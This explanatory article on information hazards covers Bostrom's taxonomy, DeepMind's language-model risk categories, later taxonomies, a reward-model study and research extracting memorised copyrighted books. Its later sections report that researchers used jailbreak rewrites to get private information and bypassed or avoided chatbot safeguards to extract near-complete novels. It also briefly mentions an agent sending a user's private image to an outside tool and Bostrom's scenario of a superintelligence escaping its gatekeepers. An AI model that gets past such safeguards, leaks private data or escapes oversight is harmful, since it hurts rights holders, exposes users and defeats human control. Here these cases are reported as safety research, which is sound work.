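# Information hazards from language models

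## What an information hazard is

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. Examples range in severity from the plans for a nuclear weapon to the ending of a film someone has yet to see. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, introduced the term and catalogued the many forms such risks can take. Writers on biological weapons, catastrophic risk and artificial intelligence then adopted the term. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a paper by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

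Everyday institutions make exceptions to the common presumption that knowledge is good and that more of it is better. Courts keep some facts from jurors to protect their impartiality, researchers running drug trials do not tell patients who has received the placebo, elections use secret ballots, and firms guard their trade secrets. Bostrom starts from exceptions like these and sets out to list the ways the truth can hurt someone.

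### The definition

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The same definition appears in his 2009 draft of the paper.

An information hazard, as Bostrom defines it, comes from true information. A leaflet that calls a cancer-causing drug safe can do great damage, but he excludes such cases, partly because many of the ways falsehood hurts people are obvious. He also excludes commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, where the harm comes from the order itself and not from anything the listeners learn about the world.

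The risk has to come from the information's spread, but that spread only has to be possible. A document in a locked drawer can be an information hazard because somebody might open the drawer. The information also doesn't have to end up causing harm. In a post on the concept, the research group Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology. The paper can be an information hazard when it is written, even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group prefers the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody can point to a specific way in which a fact might do damage.

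Information can harm the person who receives it, or it can harm others when somebody acts on it. As an example of the first, Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. She will die in peace unless the letter with the news arrives in time, in which case she will spend her last days in despair. An example of the second is a burglar learning where a family keeps its money and when the house will be empty. Some people use "information hazard" only for facts that harm the person who learns them. Convergence Analysis calls this a misuse and points out that the most worrying cases are those that harm others.

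A standard result in decision theory helps to explain why harm to others takes up so much of the subject. Suppose that a person must choose an action without knowing the state of the world, and that she cares only about how things turn out. Before she chooses, she can learn some fact at no cost. Having learnt it, she can pick whichever action now looks best, and she also remains free to do exactly what she would have done in ignorance. On average, then, she cannot expect to do worse by learning it. With *u* for the value of the outcome, *a* for her action and *o* for what she may learn:

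E[ max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*, *o*) ] ≥ max over *a* of E(*u* | *a*)

On the left she picks the best action for each thing she might learn, and the outer E averages over those possibilities. On the right she picks one action for all of them. A true fact can still mislead her on a particular occasion, but she has no reason to expect it to. The argument doesn't apply to the dying mother, because the news itself causes her pain, whatever she then does. It doesn't apply to the burglar's victims either, because they suffer from a fact that someone else learns.

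### How information travels

Bostrom classifies information hazards in two ways, by how the information passes from one person to another and by the harm it does. He distinguishes six "modes" of transfer.

A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could drive a bomb may be enough for a competent physicist to work out the rest. Even without revealing any technical details, a country that explodes a nuclear device shows every other government that it is possible, which makes attempts to copy it more likely to start and to succeed.

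An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a fact or idea that is already known. Bostrom reasons that a person who wants to do harm must search countless possible methods for a good one, and that pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search. For example, a government that talks constantly about its defences against viral attack may signal to an enemy that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an enemy who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. As an example of suppression that backfired, Bostrom cites what he describes as a rather dull book, Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

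The other three modes are less like the usual idea of a leaked secret. A *template hazard* comes from an example that others copy, often without noticing. One firm may imitate how another organises its work, though nobody has written the method down, and a child may pick up the habits of a bad role model. A *signalling hazard* comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. Some research topics attract cranks, so a serious scholar who works on one may look like a crank too. This can damage the scholar's reputation, and it can harm everyone else if the ablest researchers avoid a subject that matters. An *evocation hazard* comes from how something is told. A vivid account of an event can set off mental processes that a dry account would not, so two texts with the same facts can carry different risks.

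These modes can occur together. A new weapon may reach a rival state as stolen blueprints, but also as an idea or as a tactic that its officers have watched in use. Bostrom remarks that people are especially prone to overlook attention, template, signalling and evocation hazards.

### What the information does

Bostrom's classification by effect includes more than two dozen hazards, many of them psychological, such as spoiled surprises and damaged self-esteem. Four are clearly relevant to language models.

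An *enemy hazard* exists where information would make an actual or potential enemy stronger. Armies respond to it with camouflage and counter-intelligence. Bostrom adds that a state can create such hazards through its own research, because inventing a weapon also produces knowledge that can leak. The United States, for example, depends heavily on electronics, so it might do well not to push the development of electromagnetic pulse weapons that destroy them. He also argues that a country far ahead of its rivals may be safer if it slows its weapons development. If it can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, bringing in new generations faster leaves its lead the same size, while both sides arrive sooner at weapons that make war more destructive.

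An *intellectual property hazard* is the risk that a firm will obtain a rival's intellectual property and so weaken the rival's competitive position. The firm that obtains it may bear no ill will and simply want to sell more. It may get what it needs by taking apart the rival's product or hiring the rival's staff. Bostrom adds that where copying is easy, firms and individuals have more trouble recovering the cost of research and product development, and whole industries can suffer. He also notes that in some fields the law may already protect intellectual property too much.

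A *norm hazard* is the risk that information will upset expectations that a useful social rule depends on. In a society with little corruption, an honest person does well because most other people are honest. If information, whether true or false, leads people to believe that corruption is common, honesty starts to look foolish, more of them cheat, and the society may settle into a worse pattern that is hard to leave.

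Bostrom uses a story about a music festival to illustrate a related mechanism, the information cascade, in which accurate information about other people's choices can leave a group worse off. Hundreds of fans drive, one behind another, to a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver has a dim memory of the route, with a two in three chance of being correct. The first two cars happen to take the same road. The third driver remembers the other road, but thinks one memory is more likely to be wrong than two, and so follows the cars in front. Everyone behind does the same. There is a one in nine chance (1/3 × 1/3) that both leading drivers were wrong, in which case all the fans get lost and the organisers cancel the festival. If thick fog had stopped drivers from seeing the car ahead, about two thirds of them would have arrived, the music would have begun, and the rest could have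 found their way by the sound.

Bostrom defines an *information system hazard* as the risk that some input or interaction will adversely affect the behaviour of a non-human information system, such as a computer or network. The plainest examples are viruses and other attacks that make software fail. But he also includes systems that work exactly as their designers intended and serve a harmful purpose. For example, a later and worse government could inherit a working database of citizens. Bostrom asks how useful a twenty-first-century Stalin would find people's old emails and search queries. This second kind fits the definition a little awkwardly, because the system's behaviour has not gone wrong. It is nonetheless the part of his catalogue closest to a chatbot that correctly answers a dangerous question, a product that did not exist when he wrote.

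Bostrom's catalogue includes an entry called *artificial intelligence hazard*, by which he means a threat that comes from a program's own intelligence. He imagines a superintelligent system that can communicate with its human gatekeepers only by text, and that escapes by hacking or persuades them to release it. His table lists this hazard among the risks from information technology, but in the text he says he will mostly not count it as an information system hazard. He makes exceptions for cases such as a computer virus that infects an AI's software. A language model that tells a reader how to make a poison presents a different risk, because the danger comes from what the reader has learnt. A printed page with the same words would be dangerous for the same reason.

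### Whose hazard, and how many

Whether a fact counts as a hazard depends on the point of view. When the police learn where a fugitive is hiding, the fugitive stands to lose a great deal and the public may gain. Bostrom holds that if information enables someone to do harm rightly, the prospect of that harm is not a risk. From the fugitive's point of view, however, the possibility that somebody will report the hiding place is a real information hazard. The same is true in milder conflicts. When a job applicant loses the post to a rival who knew more, the knowledge that helped the rival was a hazard to the applicant.

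The main complaint about the concept is that almost any fact qualifies, since it would be unwelcome to somebody, useful to somebody with bad intentions, or a possible step toward a dangerous machine. A commenter on the Convergence Analysis post wondered whether all basic research would count, which would make the concept "rather vacuous". The breadth also lets people apply the term to ordinary secrets, which can mislead listeners. For example, a treasurer who has stolen from a charity could truthfully call the charity's bank statements an information hazard, because releasing them would harm the treasurer. Listeners who take the phrase to mean "something that everyone is better off not knowing" might then agree to keep the statements private.

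In his introduction, Bostrom says he wants to draw attention to risks that people overlook and to create a vocabulary for discussing them. He does not try to establish how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information, and he says that anyone drawing conclusions about policy would have to address those questions first. On this view, calling a fact an information hazard means only that it could hurt someone, and leaves open whether anyone should suppress it.

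That rebuts the idea that the concept licenses censorship, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the concept is too broad. If a label fits nearly everything, people can't tell from the label alone which facts call for caution. Anyone who uses it also has to say how likely and how large the harm is, who would suffer it, and what people would lose without the information. Convergence Analysis similarly advises against applying the label to all biological research, and the reader who had raised the worry suggested measuring how many steps separate a piece of research from a concrete danger.

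### What to do about one

Bostrom first suggests that in many cases "the best response is no response", meaning that people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist. The benefits of information may be so large that societies invest too little in it even after accounting for every risk, and ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater than those of knowledge.

Where a response makes sense, there are options besides a ban. People can put less effort into finding or spreading some kinds of information, much as someone who dislikes spoilers can skip reviews. They can also insure against the loss. If the harm comes from partial knowledge, they can supply the rest, and if it comes from how the facts are presented, they can choose another format or setting. Policy can also remove the conditions that make a fact harmful. For example, knowledge of who is likely to fall ill can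 wreck a private insurance market, but it doesn't do that damage where the state pays for everyone's care.

Bostrom is wary of secrecy. He observes that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on people with access to classified material. In Kantrowitz's account, access to deeper secrets brings these insiders higher status and is the chief source of power for many of them, so it is not surprising if they see publication as a threat to national security. They may be sincere, but they also have something to lose, so outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on keeping their dealings private. Kantrowitz went further in a 1989 essay, summarised in *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*. He argued that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits even in military technology, so an open society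 will tend to end up with better technology than a secretive one.

Bostrom ends by describing two attitudes a reader might take, without choosing between them. One is to give up the unqualified commitment to truth that universities profess and consider, with the help of outsiders who have no stake in a field, which areas of research to support and which perhaps to impede. The other is to remain loyal to free inquiry because it has done far more good than harm. He adds that perhaps the strongest argument for complete freedom of inquiry is itself based on an information hazard, a norm hazard: truthfulness is a fragile habit, and people may lose it if they permit convenient exceptions.

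### How a true fact reaches a model's answer

Bostrom's examples mostly involve people, documents and databases. A language model is a different sort of source, a program that produces text a small piece at a time. Its developers train it by running a very large body of text through it, much of it from the web, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting what comes next. They then train it further to answer questions and decline certain requests. Nobody enters facts one by one, and the weights are not a list from which a person could delete a particular fact. Companies usually build the finished model into a larger product, which may also have access to a search engine, the user's files or notes from earlier conversations.

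A true fact can get into a language model's answer in more than one way. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy, classifies incidents in which language models expose personal data, and the roles it assigns to the model include data store, search engine and inference engine. The distinction applies equally well to facts that are not about a particular person.

The model acts as a data store when it reproduces something from its training text. This is called *memorisation*. The weights hold a passage, a telephone number or a line of verse in a form that lets the model reproduce it exactly or almost exactly, without an outside source. If a website's owner takes a page down after training, the model can still repeat what the page contained.

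A model acting as a search engine finds the fact while working on the answer. Mireshghallah and Li show a case in which ChatGPT's "deep research" tool, which searches the web at length before writing a report, found the name of a person's cat. The name was in a comment in a web page's code, where few human visitors would have seen it. Websites often use questions about such details to let people recover a lost password, so a stranger who knows the answer may be able to take over the account.

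A model acts as an inference engine when it combines clues into a fact that none of its sources stated. Mireshghallah and Li mention models that work out a precise location from a seemingly anonymous photograph. The clues can also come from another model's writing. *InferPriv* (2026) tested this by giving an AI assistant stored notes about a user and asking it to draft a reply to a message for that user. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then saw only the reply and made up to three ranked guesses about the user. A guess that repeated the visible request did not count. If the reply asked for a lower-sodium meal, the second model had to name the attribute behind the request, such as high blood pressure.

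The route affects what anyone can do about the hazard. Deleting a text from the training data prevents the model from memorising it, but a search tool may still find it online. Removing it from the web as well does not help if the model can infer the same information from what remains there. Researchers have studied these routes unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92 per cent dealt with either the memorisation of training data or cryptographic protection for users' conversations. Inference, leaks through AI agents and the gathering of scattered facts by search together accounted for less than 8 per cent.

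## How information hazards differ from misuse and misinformation

A chatbot's answer can do harm because it is true, because it is false, or because the person who asked for it wants to hurt someone. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind gave each of these a category in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, published in December 2021: information hazards, misinformation harms and malicious uses. The paper's other three risk areas are discrimination and toxic language, harms from treating a chatbot as human, and economic and environmental damage. The team did the work between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and illustrated most of the paper's 21 risks with invented exchanges between a user and a model.

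### DeepMind's three information hazards

The DeepMind researchers adopted Bostrom's definition, under which the information must be true, and listed three risks.

*Leaking private information* happens when a model repeats personal details from its training text. In the paper's example, a user asks for the address and phone number of a named woman who works at Facebook, and the model supplies them. The researchers classed this risk as already observed, citing Lee Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company ScatterLab that disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. The disclosures led to a class action, and the company was fined for harvesting users' data without their consent.

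A model can *correctly infer private information* without having stored it. For example, a user might ask about a politician's personal life, and the model might work out from the politician's social media posts that they often see escorts and have two children they refuse to acknowledge. A model may also guess someone's religion or income from patterns in what other people have written.

*Leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information* extends the category to secrets that are not about a particular person, such as a military strategy, a trade secret or NASA's biggest security weakness. The researchers also include true answers that hurt the person who asks, such as a reply to a question about suicide methods or a diagnosis of severe illness given without professional support. They mention that staff in neonatal intensive care commonly withhold bad news from frail elderly relatives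 until those relatives have company. In 2021 the researchers classed this risk and the inference of private facts as "anticipated", meaning that it was not yet known how likely they were.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that information hazards can cause harm even if the technology's designer means well and the user makes no mistake. For example, a model that reveals a firm's trade secrets can damage the firm without anyone intending it. By contrast, misinformation usually does harm because somebody mistakenly believes a false answer, and malicious use by definition involves an intent to harm.

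The claim is only that information hazards *can* arise without malice or error, and several of the paper's examples involve users with bad motives. A note beside the question about the politician lists the user's intent as bribery, blackmail, stalking or harassment. In another, a user asks which members of parliament would respond best to a bribe. Both examples would fit equally well under malicious uses.

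### Whether it is true and whether the user means harm

Misuse can overlap with information hazards or misinformation because it depends on the user's intent, while the other two are distinguished by whether the content is true. Both well-meaning and malicious users can receive true or false answers.

| | The user intends harm | The user intends no harm |
|---|---|---|
| The content is true | An attacker obtains a correct recipe for a weapon: information hazard and misuse | A curious user asks about a stranger and receives her home address: information hazard |
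| The content is false | A fraudster has a model write an email that pretends to come from the victim's relative: misuse and misinformation | A user describes the symptoms of an aneurysm, and the model replies that it is probably a hangover: misinformation |

The fraudulent email and the missed aneurysm are adapted from the DeepMind paper. That paper would class deliberate falsehoods as "disinformation", under malicious uses, and reserve "misinformation" for falsehoods that weren't meant to mislead. The table counts both kinds of falsehood as misinformation because both are false.

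When an attacker obtains a weapon recipe, it is misuse because the attacker intends harm, and an information hazard because the recipe works. If a novelist obtained the same recipe for a plot and printed it in full, there would be no misuse, but the hazard would remain and would spread to the book's readers. A developer who tries to identify malicious users will therefore miss the novelist. Blocking the recipe for everyone would stop both the attacker and the novelist, but also a toxicologist who needs it for work.

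Misuse can also occur without any information hazard. Suppose a spammer uses a model to write a million different advertisements for a real shop. Every statement in them may be true, and no reader learns anything dangerous. The harm comes from the volume, so limiting the number of messages might help, but withholding facts from the spammer would not.

A false recipe for a weapon falls outside the definition of an information hazard, but it may still burn the person who prepares it or poison the neighbours. Whether this counts as misuse depends on the user's intent. Someone who asks which cleaning products are safe to combine, and gets the wrong answer, may breathe in a toxic gas without having meant any harm. A false recipe can also protect people if an attacker follows it and fails to make a weapon.

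The test is harder to apply when an answer is partly true. A recipe may have one wrong step out of ten, which a trained chemist may be able to spot and correct. A chatbot may give out a real phone number but attach it to the wrong person. With inferences, whether they are true can seem to matter little to the people affected. Weidinger and colleagues observe that a system that guesses people's sexual orientation or religion may expose them to discrimination whether or not it guesses correctly. Only the correct guesses are information hazards, but an employer who rejects someone because of a wrong guess does that person the same harm.

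Intent does not always separate information hazards from misuse either. The DeepMind paper lists surveillance and censorship under malicious uses, and gives the example of a user who has a model flag any text that criticises the government. If the model does this accurately, it produces a true list of critics, which the government can use to punish them. The list fits the definition of an information hazard as well as the home address does.

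### What changes as models become more accurate

A more accurate model misinforms people less often, but it also discloses more, unless something else stops it. Suppose that users ask a model *n* questions to which the true answers are dangerous. The model answers a share *a* of them and refuses the rest, and a share *p* of its answers are correct. Then:

dangerous facts disclosed = *n* × *a* × *p*

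false answers given = *n* × *a* × (1 − *p*)

If a language model answers 1,000 questions whose correct answers are dangerous and is right half the time, it discloses 500 dangerous facts and gives 500 false answers. At 99 per cent accuracy, it discloses 990 and gives 10 false answers. Greater accuracy turns false answers into disclosures, and only refusing more questions reduces both. To keep disclosures at 500, the more accurate model would have to refuse about half the questions.

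Recent evidence is consistent with this, though it doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, that hallucinations (false or fabricated information) have generally become less likely since January 2025, although models still often make mistakes on complex tasks. They also report controlled studies and tests which suggest that AI systems can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but say larger studies need to confirm this.

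The remedies can also conflict, because some give a model more facts and others withhold them. Developers may connect a model to an external database of current facts to make its answers more accurate, but the same kind of connection can supply a home address. Some developers leave data about pathogens out of a model's training to make it less useful for biological weapons. A developer therefore has to decide which facts a model should provide before deciding how to improve it.

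Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it and suffer more when it failed. This is possible, but it requires a large change in behaviour. The more accurate model makes one fiftieth as many errors, so the average error would have to do more than fifty times as much damage for the total harm to increase. That might happen if patients stopped seeing doctors altogether, but it seems less likely if they only checked fewer answers.

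### Where copyright and weapons fit

The DeepMind taxonomy puts copyright mainly under "undermining creative economies", in the same area as job losses and environmental harm. The main concern is that a model might produce a song or story different enough from the original to be legal but similar enough to replace it in the market. The researchers mention stories in the style of Neil Gaiman and Terry Pratchett that people had generated with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They add that such imitation might also do good by giving more people access to creative and educational work.

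Word-for-word copying gets less attention. According to the section on creative work, lawyers were still debating whether it would infringe copyright. The section on information hazards mentions copyrighted text once, as another kind of material models can memorise. In the taxonomy's account, then, a novel and a phone number can come out of a model by the same process, but it classifies them by the harm that follows. Trade secrets count as information hazards, so the two kinds of intellectual property belong to different areas, depending on whether the owner wanted to keep the material secret or sell it.

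Weapons are harder to place in the paper's categories. They appear by name under malicious uses, in an entry about the risk that a model might write malicious software or help program autonomous weapons. The paper has no entry for poisons, explosives or pathogens. Its description of information hazards includes "safety-critical information", and correct instructions for a poison would meet the definition. But the examples are about private lives, secrets and security flaws, so a reader could easily conclude that the category is about privacy. Later taxonomies mostly treated it that way.

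### What later taxonomies did with the category

*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps the name "information hazards" and sorts 939 questions that a responsible model should decline to answer directly into five of DeepMind's six areas, leaving out the one that contained creative work. Information hazards has the most questions (248), followed by malicious uses (243), discrimination and toxicity (176), misinformation (155) and harms from human–chatbot interaction (117). These counts reflect how the researchers built the set, largely by having GPT-4 generate examples for each type of harm, not how often people ask such questions.

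The dataset groups its information hazard questions by potential victim, with 136 about organisations and governments and 112 about individuals, and doesn't separate leaking information from inferring it. It puts requests for practical knowledge in other categories, with help with illegal activities under malicious uses and self-harm under human–chatbot interaction. Some requests for help with activities that are dangerous without proper knowledge or supervision come under misinformation, even though a correct answer might be an information hazard.

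This last choice follows from sorting questions, since nobody can know whether an answer is true before the model gives it. The scoring did not depend on whether an answer was true either. Wang and colleagues accepted refusals, replies that challenged the question's assumptions, and general advice with a suitable warning. They generally treated a direct answer as harmful, so a model could fail for making up an address as well as for disclosing a real one.

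Other schemes used the name "privacy" instead. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a profile of the risks from generative AI, in which data privacy is the fourth category. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a framework for people who audit AI systems, matches that category to its section on privacy and confidentiality, which includes memorisation and the extraction of training data. According to the framework, ordinary data-protection controls do not stop extraction, because an attacker can get the information from the model without access to the database that once held it. The section also covers confidential and proprietary data, so it includes much of what DeepMind's researchers meant by sensitive information, but under a name that suggests personal data.

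The change goes furthest in the AI Risk Repository, a database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, started from a 2022 version of the DeepMind taxonomy, which had reduced the three information hazards to two, and revised it as they sorted risks from other frameworks. By March 2026 the database contained 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Information hazards had become "privacy and security", a domain that also includes attacks on AI systems. The word "correctly" preserves DeepMind's criterion in one entry, which covers the loss of privacy when a system obtains, leaks or correctly infers sensitive information.

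The repository spreads other true but dangerous answers across several entries. It places weapons in the domain for malicious actors, and the reproduction of creative work in an entry on the devaluation of human effort. An entry on toxic content includes advice that is "hazardous or misleading", so it covers both true and false advice that could cause harm. Of the frameworks, 56 per cent include a risk that fits the privacy entry, and 60 per cent include one that fits the entry on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Slattery and colleagues found risks from all seven of their domains in the NIST profile, so a framework can include many of the same risks without using a category for information hazards.

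The repository deals with intent more neatly than the DeepMind paper did. It classifies each risk by domain, meaning the kind of harm, and by cause, which includes whether the harm was an expected result of what someone was trying to do. A privacy violation therefore stays in the same domain whether it is accidental or deliberate. Slattery and colleagues give the example of Samsung employees who accidentally passed confidential material to OpenAI by using ChatGPT for help with code. If an attacker extracted the same material on purpose, the risk would be in the same domain but have a different cause.

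The International AI Safety Report has no category for information hazards. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises malicious use as intentionally using AI to cause harm, and a malfunction as a system failing or operating outside its intended limits. Biological and chemical weapons come under malicious use, and hallucinations under malfunctions. The 2025 edition covered privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and mostly leaves them out. Its malfunctions do include one privacy breach, in which an AI agent sent a user's private image to an outside tool.

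These categories suit a report about the most capable systems, but they leave a gap. Suppose that a chatbot correctly tells a frightened patient that an illness is almost certainly fatal. Nobody has used the chatbot maliciously, and it has not malfunctioned unless its designers meant it to withhold such news. The systemic risks don't cover the case either, because they concern broad effects on society, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. The DeepMind researchers' category of information hazards includes the patient's distress, which neither misuse nor misinformation covers.

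### How a reward model scored the category

How developers classify risks can affect what they notice about a model's training. To train a chatbot, they often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then build a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Its scores guide the chatbot's further training. If the reward model penalizes harmful disclosures only slightly, that training will do less to discourage them.

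*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) tested whether a reward model from the AI company Anthropic treated all harms alike. The study used 38,961 conversations in which people hired by Anthropic had tried to provoke its models into harmful replies. The reward model had scored each conversation for harmlessness. The researchers grouped the conversations by topic and matched the topics to the five areas in *Do-Not-Answer*. The matching worked well for information hazards, malicious uses and hateful content, but badly for the other two, which they dropped.

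Among the attacks that succeeded, the reward model rated information hazards as less harmful on average than malicious uses or hateful content. However, only 309 of the successful attacks involved information hazards, compared with 3,498 for malicious uses, and the scores for information hazards varied more. The researchers then trained their own program to imitate Anthropic's scores and ran it on 667 questions from *Do-Not-Answer*. It also rated information hazards as the least harmful.

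The reward model may not have made an error, since leaking one person's address may well do less damage than helping someone plan a violent crime, and a sensible scoring system would reflect that. The study also took its categories from *Do-Not-Answer*, so "information hazard" meant mostly private and confidential information, a much narrower class than Bostrom's. A conversation about making illegal drugs counted as malicious use, even if every instruction in it was correct. The result is therefore little evidence about information on weapons or poisons.

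The researchers put the 667 questions to five chatbots in September 2023. The chatbots usually refused or rebutted malicious and hateful requests, but tended to answer requests for private or confidential information with some form of "I don't know". GPT-4 gave that kind of answer to 77 per cent of the information-hazard questions and refused only 20.6 per cent. When the researchers rewrote the questions using two known techniques for getting around safeguards, all three models tested were more likely to comply with requests for private or confidential information than with the others. Harandizadeh and colleagues concede that companies may have become better at detecting such tricks for the other kinds of request. The classifier that sorted the replies judged only how a model responded, so some apparent disclosures may have been made up.

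The chatbots in these tests are now several generations old, so the percentages are of historical interest. But the distinction between a refusal and "I don't know" still matters, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the information. Harandizadeh and colleagues asked whether the models would have answered if they had had the data. A search tool may now supply that data.

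## Copyrighted books and song lyrics that models reproduce

A chatbot that declines to recite a novel may still have the novel in its weights. Authors who sue AI companies tend to describe models as giant copy machines, and the companies reply that a model holds only "statistical correlations" between words. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested both descriptions on particular books and found that each fits some books but not others.

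### How researchers measure memorisation

A language model handles text in *tokens*, each of which is a word or part of one. At every step it gives each possible next token a probability, and usually the program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. To reproduce a passage, the model has to get every token right, so the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

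P(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the correct first token given the text before the passage, *p*₂ is the probability of the correct second token given that text and the correct first token, and so on.

If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each token in a 50-token passage (about 38 words), the probability that it produces the whole passage is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.95 per token, the probability falls to about 0.08, or about one in 13, and at 0.90 it falls to about 0.005, or about one in 200. Most sentences could continue in many sensible ways, so a model that was not trained on a passage will rarely assign probabilities this high to all 50 tokens.

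The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Cooper and colleagues instead calculated the probability of the second 50 tokens, which shows how often a user would get them. Running the passage through the model once yields all the probabilities, so they didn't have to sample thousands of replies. The method requires access to those probabilities, so they used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

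The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each of the 50 tokens. To check that such figures could not arise by chance, they tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. In a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the only passages Phi 4 could reproduce were famous quotations found across the web, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The researchers also tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold.

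Failure to extract a passage is weaker evidence about what a model has memorised than success, since a different prompt might have worked. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 50 tokens at a time from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, they could extract about 12.5 per cent of the novel. With 800 tokens at a time, the share rose to nearly 80 per cent. The weights were the same in both tests, so the lower figure understated what the model had memorised.

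### Why averages mislead

The revised version of the study covers 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used as training data. The researchers tested overlapping 100-token passages through to the end of each book, with each passage starting ten characters after the previous one. *The Great Gatsby* alone produced about 27,000 passages.

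Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages randomly sampled from Books3, but it had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. Companies facing lawsuits cite averages like the 0.6 per cent figure when they call memorisation a rare bug.

The table compares that Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each figure is the share of the book within 50-token passages that the model would reproduce at least that often.

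| Model | Book | At least 1% of tries | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

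The most heavily memorised books tend to be popular ones, which are widely quoted, so the same sentences may appear many times in a model's training data. Developers' choices also matter. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4 and 6 per cent for models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Among Meta's models, newer versions had usually memorised more than older ones of the same size.

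These figures describe fragments. Extracting a whole book this way would require already having half of it to supply the prompts. Random sampling is also very unlikely to produce an exact copy of a novel. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.99, it would reproduce a 100,000-token novel in full with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁶.

Cooper and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could produce a continuous copy of the Harry Potter novel. They gave the model the book's first few words and let it continue from its own output, using a search for the most probable continuation instead of picking at random. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter's heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call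 this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models without releasing the weights, and add safeguards, including some meant to stop the models from reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still extract whole books from such models. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

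The researchers chose 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. Eleven were still in copyright in the United States. As a control, they added *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after the developers had gathered the models' training data. For each book, they gave the model a short opening and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book.

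Over such a long text, a single changed comma would make an exact comparison fail, so they devised a measure called *near-verbatim recall*. A program finds runs of words that are the same in the book and the output, and joins neighbouring runs if only a few words separate them. It then throws away every joined block with fewer than 100 matching words, so that stock phrases don't count. With *m* for the matching words that remain:

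near-verbatim recall = *m* ÷ number of words in the book

The measure excludes passages reproduced out of order and counts repeated ones only once, so it is more likely to understate copying than overstate it. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the American edition of the first novel in the series.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Safeguards | Cost of the continuation requests |
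|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Researchers bypassed them | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No bypass needed to begin, but researchers avoided a filter against reciting copyrighted text | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | Researchers met none on this book | $8.16 |
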